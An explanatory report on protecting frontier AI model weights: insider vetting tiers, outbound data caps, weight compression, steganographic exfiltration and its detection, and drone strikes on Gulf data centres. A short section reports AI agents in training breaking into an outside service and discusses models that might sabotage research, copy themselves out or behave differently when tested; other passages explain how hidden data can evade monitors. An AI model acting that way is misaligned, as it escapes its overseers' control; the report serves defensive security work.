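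The lack of public cases is fairly good evidence against large leaks by people who want money or attention, but poor evidence against quiet theft by a state. Suppose three foreign agencies had each stolen a leading model, and each theft had a 20 per cent chance of becoming public. The chance that all three would stay secret is about 51 per cent, so the lack of public cases would be unsurprising. If the thieves were instead criminals who wanted to sell or publish the weights, and each theft had a 90 per cent chance of becoming public, the chance that all three would stay secret would be only 0.1 per cent. These probabilities are invented, but the difference between the two cases is probably real.

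### Who can reach the weights and the machines

Companies have four main ways to limit what insiders can do, and how well each works depends on the job. Vetting means checking people before they get access and at intervals afterwards. Least access means giving each person only the access their job requires. Two-person approval prevents anyone from carrying out a dangerous action alone, and logging records what everyone did.

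| Who | Vetting | Least access | Two-person approval | Logging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Practical, since they are long-term employees | Lets them run a model without being able to copy its weights | Suits exports of weights, but not daily experiments | Can reveal unusual copying, but not what they memorise |
| Administrators | Worth the most effort, since a few people have great power | Keeps control of servers, permissions and logs in different hands | Very useful for changes to permissions and encryption keys | Works only if they cannot edit the records |
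| Cloud staff | Up to the provider, so the customer relies on the contract | Can keep the provider out of the customer's software and keys | Lets the customer approve each visit or login | Useful if the customer gets its own copy |
| Repair technicians | Difficult for short assignments | Confines them to one rack and to wiped or encrypted drives | An escort serves as the second person | Records doors and parts, but not every action at the rack |
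| Builders | Difficult with thousands of workers from many firms | Keeps them out of halls already in use | Seldom practical, so inspection has to replace it | Shows who was on site when a problem comes to light |

Limiting how many people can access the weights is probably the best-value protection against insiders. Suppose one employee in 500 is working for somebody else. If 500 people can copy the weights, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them is disloyal. Cutting the number to 50 reduces the chance to about 10 per cent without any improvement in vetting. Two-person approval helps further, because the chance that both members of a randomly chosen pair are disloyal is about one in 250,000. The real risk is higher, since a state can deliberately recruit two people, and a busy colleague may approve a request without reading it.

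Administrators need the closest attention because their job is to change other people's permissions. Edward Snowden, who took a huge number of files from the US National Security Agency in 2013, had passed government vetting and worked as a systems administrator. The agency evidently did not think better background checks would be enough, because it responded with a two-person rule for administrators and a plan to replace most of them with automated systems.

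An AI company that rents its computers can interview its own researchers, but it may never learn the names of the cloud provider's staff who run those computers. Encryption helps protect stored weights from these staff, but only some chips can protect weights in use from whoever controls the server.

Technicians and builders are the hardest insiders to vet when a data centre is built quickly. Thousands of people may be on site at once, and broken hardware needs constant repair. A site manager who turns away every contractor with incomplete paperwork will miss the opening date, but letting them in means relying on escorts, locked racks and inspections. Builders pose a risk even before the weights arrive, because they can see or alter cable routes and door controls that will still be there afterwards.

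### The SL5 draft's five tiers

The most detailed public proposal for vetting AI staff is in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from the industry task force that Thiergart co-leads. It sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, by how close the job comes to the most important models and equipment. These levels are different from RAND's security levels, which rate a company's defences. A single company at SL5 would have staff at all five sensitivity levels.

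SenL-1 is for ordinary corporate access. People at SenL-1 and SenL-2 sign a standard confidentiality agreement and accept periodic criminal-record checks and audits of their accounts. At SenL-3 they must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. SenL-4 adds interviews with the employee and referees, a duty to report travel, and an acknowledgement of the two-person rules. SenL-5 is for custodians of the weights. The company closely monitors their use of the most sensitive systems and restricts what they may do after they leave.

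Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the US government's security clearance form. The company checks people again every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, or sooner if monitoring raises a concern. At least one SenL-5 custodian must take part in approving any operation on the weights. Everyone except SenL-5 staff, including SenL-4 employees and suppliers replacing parts, needs an escort to enter the protected areas. Two authorised people must be present there at all times.

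The drafters doubt that this is enough. They are concerned with state operations comparable to 1,000 highly skilled people working for years, with budgets of up to $1 billion. They describe the tiers as the strongest feasible private imitation of government clearances, and list whether private vetting is adequate as an open question. A company can search public records and call referees, but it cannot consult intelligence files. Lying on the government's form is also a federal crime, while someone who lies to an employer usually risks only losing the job. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that companies may need classified contracts, information from the government or a new law.

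Government help would improve the checks but not make them reliable. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, held a clearance and passed two polygraph tests during the nine years he sold secrets to Moscow. A state can also recruit or threaten somebody after vetting. This is a good argument for the draft's use of two-person approval alongside the tiers, because that rule still helps when vetting has failed.

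### Privacy, discrimination and slower work

The US government's background-check form, the SF-86, asks about money, drug use, foreign relatives and some mental health treatment. Many people would accept such questions from a government before it shows them military secrets, but not from an employer that also decides their pay and promotion. The government's catalogue of security controls, on which the SL5 draft builds, warns that using personnel records to look for insider threats can raise serious privacy concerns, and recommends involving lawyers. The records could also be stolen. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on about 21.5 million people, which would be valuable to any foreign agency looking for recruits. An AI company that collected the same details and stored them in ordinary office software could make its insider problem worse.

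Discrimination is a serious risk because many AI researchers were born abroad. US law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, and often by citizenship. A rule about foreign contacts applies to everyone, but it is a much greater burden for somebody whose parents live in Shanghai or Riyadh. The US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, in 2022 after several cases against academics collapsed and critics said it encouraged suspicion of people of Chinese descent.

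Ding is a Chinese national and the OpenAI engineer is a Saudi, but two cases are too few to estimate a rate of disloyalty for either nationality, and Snowden and Ames were Americans. Nationality may help a company judge the pressure a foreign government could put on an employee's family. But it is a poor substitute for controls on what every employee can copy, and a company that relies on it will lose good researchers and still fail to catch disloyal citizens.

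The delay is easiest to see in repairs. If a protected hall needs 30 two-hour repair visits a day, escorting the technicians takes 60 hours of SenL-5 staff time a day, or seven to eight full shifts. The technicians also lose time waiting for an escort. Requiring a second signature for routine experiments would delay researchers too, and people who find a control unbearable tend to look for a way round it.

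Companies can reduce all three burdens by applying the strictest rules to very few people. If most researchers can use a model through restricted tools and never touch its weights, they don't need the most intrusive checks or constant approvals. This approach helps less with repairs, because somebody has to go into the hall. A company could put the hall's most failure-prone equipment outside the protected area, but would have to decide that before construction.

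### AI agents as insiders

AI agents increasingly have their own logins, and they write and run code inside the companies that make them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was training broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI has since removed live internet access from its frontier training, as it explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned or compromised model as a distinct kind of insider that might sabotage research or copy itself to outside systems. They expect defences against states to cover much of this risk, but their first draft includes no measures specific to it. Least access and logging work well for models, since a company can give an agent narrow permissions and record every command. Vetting works poorly because a model has no employment history or referees, and even in extensive testing it may behave differently when it recognises a test.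 Two-person approval also loses much of its value if both approvers are copies of the same model, because whatever misled the first will probably mislead the second. For exports of weights and changes to permissions, at least one approver should be a person who has time to read the request.

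## Limiting how much data can leave: Anthropic's defence of model weights

An intruder or disloyal employee who gets past vetting and approval rules still has to get the weights out of the data centre. An outbound data limit, or egress limit, slows this down by capping how fast data can leave the protected network. Weights are much larger than the answers a model normally sends out, so a cap can let the answers through and still make a full copy of the model very slow to remove. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in May 2025 that it had started to use such limits.

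### How a cap delays theft

The time a thief needs is

*t* = *S* / (*k* × *r* × *a*)

where *S* is the size of the weights, *k* is the number of times smaller the thief can make them, *r* is the cap, and *a* is the share of the cap that the thief can use unnoticed. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes (TB).

| Situation | Time to remove 2 TB |
|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s link with no cap | 27 minutes |
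| Cap of 1 MB/s, all of it used by the thief | 23 days |
| Cap of 1 MB/s, a tenth of it used | 231 days |
| The same, with the weights compressed 16-fold | 14 days |

The 1 MB/s is an illustration, since Anthropic's announcement gave no figure for its own cap.

A delay is useful if the owner finds the thief before the copy is complete, or if the model is out of date by then. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula and adds a fixed chance *p* of detection each day, so that a theft lasting *t* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*t*. If *p* is 1 per cent, a theft that takes 231 days has about a 10 per cent chance of success, and one that takes 14 days about 87 per cent. A fixed daily chance is probably too optimistic against a state, whose intrusions can go unnoticed for years, so even 231 days may not be enough.

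The cap also has to apply to the total data leaving through all exits. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a thief who controls 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If a company has ten sites with copies of the same model and a separate 1 MB/s cap on each, a thief inside all ten can steal the model in 23 days instead of 231 by taking a different tenth of the weights from each.

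### What Anthropic announced in 2025

Anthropic adopted the limits as part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections in its safety policy. ASL-3 is separate from RAND's SL3, despite the similar name. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to a new model, Claude Opus 4, as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

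The security half of ASL-3 had more than 100 controls, most of which followed ordinary good practice. The limits on outbound data were the exception. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* calls them "preliminary", and the longer *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls them experimental. In May 2025 they worked mainly as an alarm, since unusually heavy traffic could reveal a theft in progress, which security systems could then block. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until stealing the weights undetected became very difficult, even for an attacker who had taken over much of its network.

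To set a limit, engineers first had to find out what data was leaving the company's systems and why, and Anthropic said that this had already improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. It also saw the limits as preparation for air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside, in case it ever had to keep the weights on one.

### The attackers Anthropic excluded

Anthropic claimed to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Under its policy, these attackers included activists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and state hacking campaigns that use broad, untargeted methods. The claim did not cover state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, or the roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources and the skill to build new attacks on unknown software flaws.

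It also excluded "sophisticated" insiders, meaning anyone, whatever their skill, who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The claim therefore left out the insiders best placed to steal the weights, although Anthropic required a second person to approve their access. In this respect, ASL-3 covered less than RAND's SL3, which is supposed to stop insiders.

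Anthropic broadened this exclusion on 14 May 2025, eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4. Until then the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to the company's version history (Anthropic, 2026). The timing suggests that Anthropic narrowed the standard to something it could meet by the launch date, though it published the change and called it a minor revision. If so, the company changed the requirement instead of delaying the launch, which is a milder form of the problem on building sites that open before their perimeter systems work.

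The reason the policy gave for leaving out states was that Anthropic expected testing to confirm that the model would not add much to a state's ability to do harm. This reasoning makes sense for biological weapons, which a capable state can develop without Claude, but not for a state that wants a leading model for its economy, armed forces or hackers.

Newer models have made the gap more serious. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's assessment of its own risks, describes how Anthropic kept a model called Mythos 5 from general release because of its hacking ability. The public model, Fable 5, has the same weights but more filters to block dangerous requests. Those filters are separate from the weights, so a thief who copied Fable 5's weights would have Mythos 5.

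### Anthropic's position in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. The policy now relies on a public list of safety goals, called the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and on regular Risk Reports. In the first report, Anthropic assessed several kinds of catastrophic risk given its models' abilities and its own protections.

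In the roadmap, Anthropic (2026) promises to keep its protections at least as rigorous as they are now but allows the specific tools to change, so it has not promised to keep a cap on outgoing data. It "hopes and expects" to stay highly protected against most attackers, and says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". This is more candid than a guarantee would be, but it gives outsiders nothing to check. The public version also reasonably omits details that might help an attacker, which again prevents outsiders from checking the protections.

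Anthropic's view of isolated networks changed during the year. In May, according to its *Previous goals* (2026), it doubted that they were feasible within one or two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built trial environments to measure how much isolation would slow its staff, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". It had given less attention to the physical security such a network would need.

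The October roadmap also added goals for the physical security of data centres and the security of the underlying computing platform. Anthropic said these mattered more as it built more of its own data centres and rented more whole machines. It aims to achieve "a strong majority" of these and other security improvements by 1 July 2027. Construction was already speeding up when the company set the goals, and some of the security work will probably finish after the first new halls open. A site could open without controls it needs, depending on which improvements come last, and the public roadmap does not give their order.

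### Why customers set a minimum

The operator of a public AI service cannot set the cap below the traffic its customers need. In one of Brown and colleagues' usage patterns, an average user receives ten 500-word pages of text a day, which is 30 kilobytes at six bytes a word. The table applies this figure to services of different sizes, assuming that a thief can use a tenth of the traffic to remove a 2 TB model.

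| Daily users | Text sent per day | Lowest workable cap | Time to steal the model | Time with 16-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 30 GB | 0.35 MB/s | 667 days | 42 days |
| 10 million | 300 GB | 3.5 MB/s | 67 days | 4 days |
| 100 million | 3 TB | 35 MB/s | 7 days | 10 hours |

The illustration's 1 MB/s cap would therefore suit a service with about three million users. With a hundred million users, it would block nearly all answers. Real caps also have to be higher than these averages because people use the service more at some hours than at others.

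The protection weakens as a service grows, because the service can grow a hundredfold while the model stays the same size. Output other than text weakens it further. For example, half an hour of compressed speech a day, at 32 kilobits a second, comes to about 7 MB per user, about 240 times as much as the text.

The operator can divide the customers among many sites and cap the data leaving each one. With a hundred sites, a service with 100 million users would need a cap of only 0.35 MB/s at each, and a thief inside one of them would again need 667 days to steal the weights. But someone would have to build and staff all hundred sites and guard a copy of the weights at each.

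A model that a company uses only for its own research is much easier to protect this way, because its answers can stay inside the network.

### Compressing stolen weights

The number of parameters in a model gives only a rough idea of how much data a thief must transfer. Companies already compress models up to about fourfold to run them more cheaply, but the compressed version must work immediately. A thief can compress the weights much further and repair the damage later on other computers.

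To find out how much this helps, Brown and colleagues compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters, and then trained it further to restore its abilities. The extra training used a billion tokens (words or pieces of words), about 0.01 per cent of the amount used in its original training. At 1.15 bits per parameter, the restored model's accuracy on a broad test of knowledge was only 1.6 per cent lower than the original's. A model with random weights did no better than guessing after the same extra training, so the knowledge must have survived in the compressed copy.

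The paper calls this 16-fold compression, though going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. With the lower compression, the last theft in the first table would take about 17 days instead of 14, which makes little practical difference.

It is less clear how well larger models compress. Brown and colleagues suggest that they compress even better, and that a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink 160-fold, which would cut the 231-day theft to about a day and a half. But they based this on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not on how well a restored model performed. When they compressed a 7-billion-parameter model to 1.52 bits per parameter, the restored version scored 48.5 on the knowledge test, whereas the original's makers reported about 70. The restored version had only a twentieth as much repair training, so the result neither supports nor refutes the prediction.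 For a trillion-parameter model, 16-fold compression is a sensible planning assumption, though a cautious operator would allow for more.

Brown and colleagues also tested defences, including ways to make weights harder to compress. They preferred a hidden mark in the weights, which takes few resources to add and is fairly hard to remove. The mark would help the owner prove where a stolen model came from, but it would not slow the theft. It might deter a company that wanted to sell the model openly, but it would do little to deter an intelligence agency that used the model in secret.

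### Checking answers for hidden data

An operator can also reduce *a*, the share of the traffic that a thief can use. Sending raw weights over a customer connection would look odd, so a careful thief would hide them in ordinary answers, a technique called steganography. An answer can plausibly be worded in many ways, and a compromised server can encode data in its choice of wording. Simple filters look for strange strings or unlikely sentences, but a skilled attacker can evade them.

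The more promising defence is to repeat the calculation on a trusted machine. A language model chooses each token partly by chance, using random numbers generated from a recorded value called the seed. If the trusted machine processes the same request with the same seed, it should produce the same tokens. A server that is hiding data in its output has to produce some different ones. But machines that aren't hiding data also differ sometimes, because of tiny rounding differences in their arithmetic.

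Rinberg and colleagues measured these honest differences in four open models and calculated how much data a thief could hide among them. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the limit was less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic. If a service with a 1 TB model sends out about a terabyte a day, the theft would take more than 200 days instead of one. With the 1 MB/s cap and the 2 TB model, reducing *a* from a tenth to 0.5 per cent would lengthen the theft from 231 days to more than 12 years. With 16-fold compression, the theft would still take about 290 days.

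False alarms were a weakness. The paper gives a false-alarm rate below 1 per cent in one place and 0.01 per cent in another. Because the method judges each token separately, even at the lower rate it would flag about one in ten honest answers of 1,000 tokens, too many for any security team to investigate.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr dealt with this problem in an October 2026 follow-up, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*. They built a monitor that adds up weak evidence over many answers and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1 per cent. This guarantee holds only while the customers' requests, the model and the equipment stay similar to those the operator used to set up the monitor. For each of four models, they used 250 honest answers to learn what normal differences look like. They then ran the monitor on 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers.

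The monitor caught every attacker who did not know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and never raised an alarm on honest traffic. The earlier method, as Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues applied it, missed all of these attacks and raised an alarm on every honest stream.

An attacker who knew the seed was much harder to catch, because they could choose to hide data only where honest machines also tend to disagree. The monitor detected every such attack at 0.026 bits per token on one 32-billion-parameter model, but none on a 30-billion-parameter model with a different design, even at the higher rate of 0.030 bits per token. Watching for longer would not necessarily help, since evidence builds up only if differences occur more often than normal.

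That second rate is about a thousandth of the traffic, assuming four bytes a token. If the result held for a much larger model, a thief who controlled every server of the service with 100 million users could remove about 2.9 GB a day. Stealing the 2 TB model would then take roughly 700 days, or 44 days with 16-fold compression. Without the monitor, a thief using a tenth of the traffic would need 7 days, or 10 hours with the same compression. The monitor therefore restores much, but not all, of the delay that a large service loses.

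This defence works only if the attacker has not also compromised the machine that does the checking. Anthropic, which employs a co-author of both papers, has a prototype of such a check running on its public service. It presents the check mainly as a way to confirm that answers come from the right weights, which would also reveal some kinds of tampering. The company now digitally signs all internal traffic between its models and other systems, which has revealed one rare, harmless fault. It has not published a detection rate for hidden data on its own models.

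### Compressing legitimate answers

If customers' answers took up less space, the operator could lower the cap without blocking them. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways to shrink the answers.

The first is lossless. Language models predict text well, so the sender needs to transmit only what a copy of the same model at the other end would fail to predict. On real chatbot conversations, this reduced answers to 18 per cent of their original size, and small add-ons trained for particular subjects reduced them to about 10 per cent. For the service with 10 million users, a tenfold reduction would lower the cap from 3.5 to 0.35 MB/s and increase the time needed to steal the compressed weights from 4 days to 42.

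The second method has the model rewrite its answer as briefly as possible before it is compressed. On competition mathematics problems, this reduced answers to 3 to 4 per cent of their original size, about half the size achieved by compression alone on the same problems. Customers would receive a different, shorter answer, which may suit a calculation better than an explanation.

In the third and most extreme method, a small model outside the cap drafts an answer and sends ten yes-or-no questions about it to a large model inside. The large model sends back only the answers, which take ten bits, and the small model revises its draft. A hundred million such exchanges a day would send out 125 MB. A thief using all of that capacity would need about 44 years to remove 2 TB, or nearly three years with 16-fold compression.

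The results are not yet good enough for most customers who pay for a leading model. On the easier tests, the small model solved 23 to 72 per cent of the problems that it had first failed and the large model had solved. On the harder tests, it solved 7 to 38 per cent. Much of the gain came from the small model checking its own work. On one set of school mathematics problems, it solved 19 per cent of such problems when it answered its own questions and 23 per cent when the large model answered them. The large model also had the correct solution in these tests, which it would not have for a real customer's question.

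Ordinary compression looks more practical, but the models at both ends must make exactly the same calculations, because small rounding differences can ruin the decoding. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues also warn that thieves can use the same methods to get more information out with each bit.

### The SL5 draft's hardware cap

An intruder who takes over the machine that enforces a software cap may be able to remove the cap. In the SL5 draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues therefore want hardware to enforce the limit. They put the most important models in "weight enclaves", isolated sections of a network that is itself cut off from the internet. A device at the boundary limits how much data can leave, whether or not anyone has noticed an attack. RAND's design goes further by using one-way links.

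The draft lets each company choose its own limit, based on the size of the model and how long a theft would have to take to be useless. It assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave, and calls for other controls if they are not. This assumption is easier to meet than it would be for a public chatbot, because the draft is mainly for companies whose models do research internally. The draft also suggests ways to send less data, such as removing a model's written reasoning from its answers, or having the model send out a short plan for an experiment that weaker models outside the enclave then carry out.

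The hardware cap conflicts with training one model at several sites. During training, the machines must regularly combine their corrections to the weights, and without compression each set of corrections is about as large as the model. To send 2 TB once a day, a site would need a connection of about 23 MB/s, and a thief who took over that connection could copy out the whole model in a day. At 1 MB/s, a single exchange would take 23 days. A cap low enough to guard against theft would therefore rule out this kind of training, unless the sites could make do with far smaller or less frequent exchanges.

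Thiergart and colleagues accept that each enclave has to fit inside one facility and that no network may connect two enclaves directly. Anything too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted drives. They suggest that some kinds of training might work with one delivery of drives a day, but call this speculative. They list the whole problem as an open question, including whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a leading state, even with several encryption devices in a row.

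The conflict matters now because companies are already choosing sites. In November 2025 Microsoft said it was linking AI data centres in Wisconsin and Georgia so they could work on the same training run. Spreading a run over several sites can help a company build quickly, because it can use power wherever it is available. A company that plans its buildings around fast links between them may later have to give up that way of training to adopt this cap.

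### Thefts and attacks that caps do not stop

Small secrets, such as the documents that Ding took from Google, can be stolen under almost any cap. At 0.1 MB/s, two gigabytes of documents would take less than six hours to transfer. At the rate at which data got past the October monitor, leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take about 8,400 tokens, or about 30 answers of the average length in that experiment.

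A network cap also does not stop someone from carrying data out on a portable drive. An ordinary drive can hold 2 TB and, at 500 MB/s, fill up in a little over an hour. Brown and colleagues exclude this route from their calculations by assuming that the thief has no physical access. The route matters more under the SL5 draft, because staff would regularly carry drives out of the enclaves. Encryption protects those drives only if the thief cannot also obtain the key.

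Sabotage needs little or no outbound traffic, because the attacker has to get commands in, and those commands can be very small.

A cap on outgoing data also doesn't stop people from using a model without permission. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they could reach Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, and that it was exposed for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic cut off the access on the day it found out, and nobody took any weights.

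Finally, a competitor can train its own model on another model's answers, a method called distillation. The copy is usually much weaker than the original, but making it requires no break-in. Ten million answers of 4 kilobytes each come to 40 GB, a fiftieth the size of the 2 TB model, and they leave as ordinary customer traffic. To catch this, the operator has to look for suspicious accounts and patterns of questions.

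## Physical attack: the drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres

Caps on outgoing data, background checks and firmware audits don't protect data centres from physical attack. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres and studies their failures, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. In September Amazon told customers that some of their data was permanently lost.

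### What the drones hit

The US and Israel had begun bombing Iran on 28 February, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), first blamed falling "objects" for a fire and a power shutdown at one UAE site, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. The Stack reports that AWS did not mention drones until almost 36 hours after its first notice of disruption.

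The strikes damaged the buildings and cut the power supply to the equipment. Putting out the fires then caused water damage, which can ruin servers that the explosions left intact.

AWS divides its service into regions, and each region into several availability zones, which are separate data centres or groups of data centres. The drones disabled two of the UAE region's three zones. The third kept running, although some of its services faltered because they depended on the other two. Bahrain, a separate region, lost one zone to a power fault.

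The outage degraded or stopped more than 109 AWS services in the UAE, including basic computing, storage and databases, according to The Free Press Journal. Customers of three large banks (Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank) had problems, as did users of the ride-hailing and delivery company Careem, two payments firms and the data company Snowflake.

Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps said it had targeted the Bahrain site because AWS hosted US military work there. AWS declined to comment. An Air Force contractor told DefenseScoop that more sensitive government work stays in facilities inside the US, but that contractors' data and other non-operational data may have been affected. The Guards' explanation fits the damage poorly, because the two direct hits were in the UAE, while the drone in Bahrain landed near the building. A scholar at Georgia Tech considers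 it unclear whether Iran was aiming at the Bahrain site.

Iran carried out or claimed further attacks in the following months. The table's sources are SMEX, a digital rights group, for late March; News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026) and China Daily (2026) for April; and BTW Media for July.

| Date in 2026 | Reported attack | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Drones hit two AWS sites in the UAE and land near one in Bahrain | AWS confirmed the damage |
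| Late March | Further damage to AWS in Bahrain | Civil society and press reports |
| 1 April | Strike on an AWS site in Bahrain | Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire |
| 2 April | Iran says it has hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai | Dubai's government denied it |
| 21 July | Iran says cruise missiles have destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain | None from AWS, Bahrain or the US |

Both sides had reasons to mislead. Iran wanted its attacks to look effective, and the Gulf governments wanted to reassure investors. DW reports that the investigative group Bellingcat found evidence that UAE authorities repeatedly played down the effects of Iranian drones. This makes Dubai's denial less credible, but nobody seems to have produced evidence of damage at the Oracle site.

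Iran's reasons changed as well. According to Ynetnews' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*, the Guards presented the April strike as revenge for assassinations. According to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026), the July claim was a response to US strikes on a nuclear power station under construction at Darkhovin. An operator that refuses all military customers might still be a target for such retaliation just because it is American.

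### Why three zones were not enough

Each availability zone has its own power, cooling and network connections, so a fire or a failed generator in one should leave the others running. Customers can keep copies of their data in two or three zones and switch between them automatically. AWS places all the zones of a region within 100 kilometres of one another. A signal can travel that distance and back through optical fibre in about a thousandth of a second, so a database can save each change in several zones before confirming it to the user.

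The arrangement works because accidents in different zones are mostly independent. But an attacker can choose to hit several zones at once, and a separation of 100 kilometres does not protect them from a Shahed drone, which has an estimated range of well over 1,000 kilometres.

Spare capacity runs out quickly when more than one zone fails. If three equal zones each run at two thirds of their capacity and one fails, the other two can just handle all the work. If two fail, the remaining zone can handle only half of it. An Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2026) made the same point about losing several data centres together. Some databases also accept changes only when most of their copies can agree, so if only one copy out of three survives, it may be intact but unusable for new transactions.

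Copies in another region would have survived. They cost more, and they usually lag slightly behind the original because of the distance. Some customers also face legal limits on sending data abroad, and a small country may have only one region. A bank that has to keep its records in Bahrain may have seen three zones as the safest option.

### From outage to permanent loss

In the first days of the war, AWS advised customers to recover their systems from remote backups in other regions, "ideally in Europe", 404 Media reported. A second Bahrain zone failed in April, which took the whole region offline. On 30 April, AWS repeated its advice and said restoring Bahrain would take several months.

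AWS gave up on recovering some of the data on 15 September. Customers who had kept data only in the Bahrain region, or only in one of the UAE zones, would not get it back, according to two updates described in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026). AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones. One of these had been running normally in early March, so its condition had evidently worsened, perhaps because it relied on systems it shared with the damaged zones.

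Customers who lost data in the UAE had kept it in a single zone instead of spreading copies across several, as the design intends. In Bahrain, a customer could have spread copies across the region's zones and still lost everything. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports Amazon's explanation that the damage exceeded what its multi-zone services can withstand.

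AWS said that most customers had already resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. No figure for the amount of data lost has been found. According to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026), AWS had "exhausted every option" in Bahrain and promised its next update there for early 2027. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that AWS was replacing equipment in the UAE and would say more "in the coming months". AWS gave no date for reopening either region.

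### Attacks before and beyond the Gulf

In 2023 the Uptime Institute said that it had recorded no outage caused by sabotage in 27 years. Designers could reasonably conclude that power failures, fires and human error deserved most of their attention. But the record covered only incidents that the institute knew about, nearly all of them in peacetime, so it could not show how a cloud region would fare in a war.

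In June 2022 Microsoft reported that an early Russian cruise missile attack had targeted a Ukrainian government data centre, so the "firsts" that commentators claim for the Gulf strikes apply only to commercial sites. Ukraine had changed its law shortly before the invasion so that it could move government data to commercial clouds, and much of that data went to data centres elsewhere in Europe. Hall (2026) writes in *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* that by October 2026 attacks in Russia, Ukraine and the Gulf had made data centres a new front in war. SMEX cites reports that US and Israeli forces struck at least two data centres in Tehran, one of them reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guards.

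*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, predicts that other countries will follow Iran's example. Armed forces now run important systems on commercial clouds. Ukraine's battlefield management system runs on one, and AWS hosts Maven, an American military system made by Palantir. Destroying a data centre that serves both soldiers and civilians can therefore make military sense.

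It is harder to say whether such an attack is legal, a question The Intercept (2026) raised soon after the first strikes. Under the laws of war, a civilian building can become a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. The attacker must still weigh the expected harm to civilians. A bank that rents servers has no practical way to find out whether another customer's work has made the building a target.

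### What carries over to AI sites

The damaged sites were general cloud data centres, not campuses for training large models. Losing machines would probably hurt an AI company more than losing data.

The most valuable data would fit on a few portable drives, even though a full checkpoint can be several times larger than the model's weights. A company that sent an encrypted checkpoint to a distant vault every day would lose at most about a day of training in an attack. Epoch AI's estimates put the value of that day at a little over $20 million for a one-gigawatt site. A strict cap on outgoing data would make each transfer take weeks, so the company would have to carry the drives by hand or make a carefully guarded exception to the cap. It would then have another copy to protect.

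Replacing the computers would be much harder. A bank can restart its payment system on a modest number of ordinary servers in Frankfurt, but a large training run needs tens of thousands of linked accelerators. SemiAnalysis found in September that almost none were left to rent. Even with a perfect checkpoint, the company might have nowhere to resume training.

A training campus is also less able to keep working when partly damaged. Engineers could probably restart a run if an explosion destroyed a tenth of the accelerators, but losing the main substation or the pipes that serve every building would stop the whole run. A drone could reach the outdoor chillers without penetrating a wall. A run spread over several distant sites would be less exposed, but it needs fast connections that a strict cap on outgoing data would rule out.

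The possible losses are large compared with the price of the weapon. The September announcement came 198 days after the strikes. A one-gigawatt AI site idle for that long would waste about $4.2 billion, before any repairs, based on Epoch AI's figure of about $650 million a month. Analysts commonly estimate that a Shahed costs $20,000 to $50,000. These figures make Gladstone AI's claim that a $20,000 attack could close a data centre for six months seem less far-fetched. The comparison is loose, because Iran may have launched many drones for each one that got through, and Gladstone AI was probably describing covert sabotage rather than open war.

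The strikes do not show whether anyone could steal model weights from a bombed building. Broken walls, emergency crews and hurried removal of equipment would make theft easier. Encrypting the stored weights and keeping the keys elsewhere would provide some protection if guards and door controls failed.

### The redesign in Abu Dhabi

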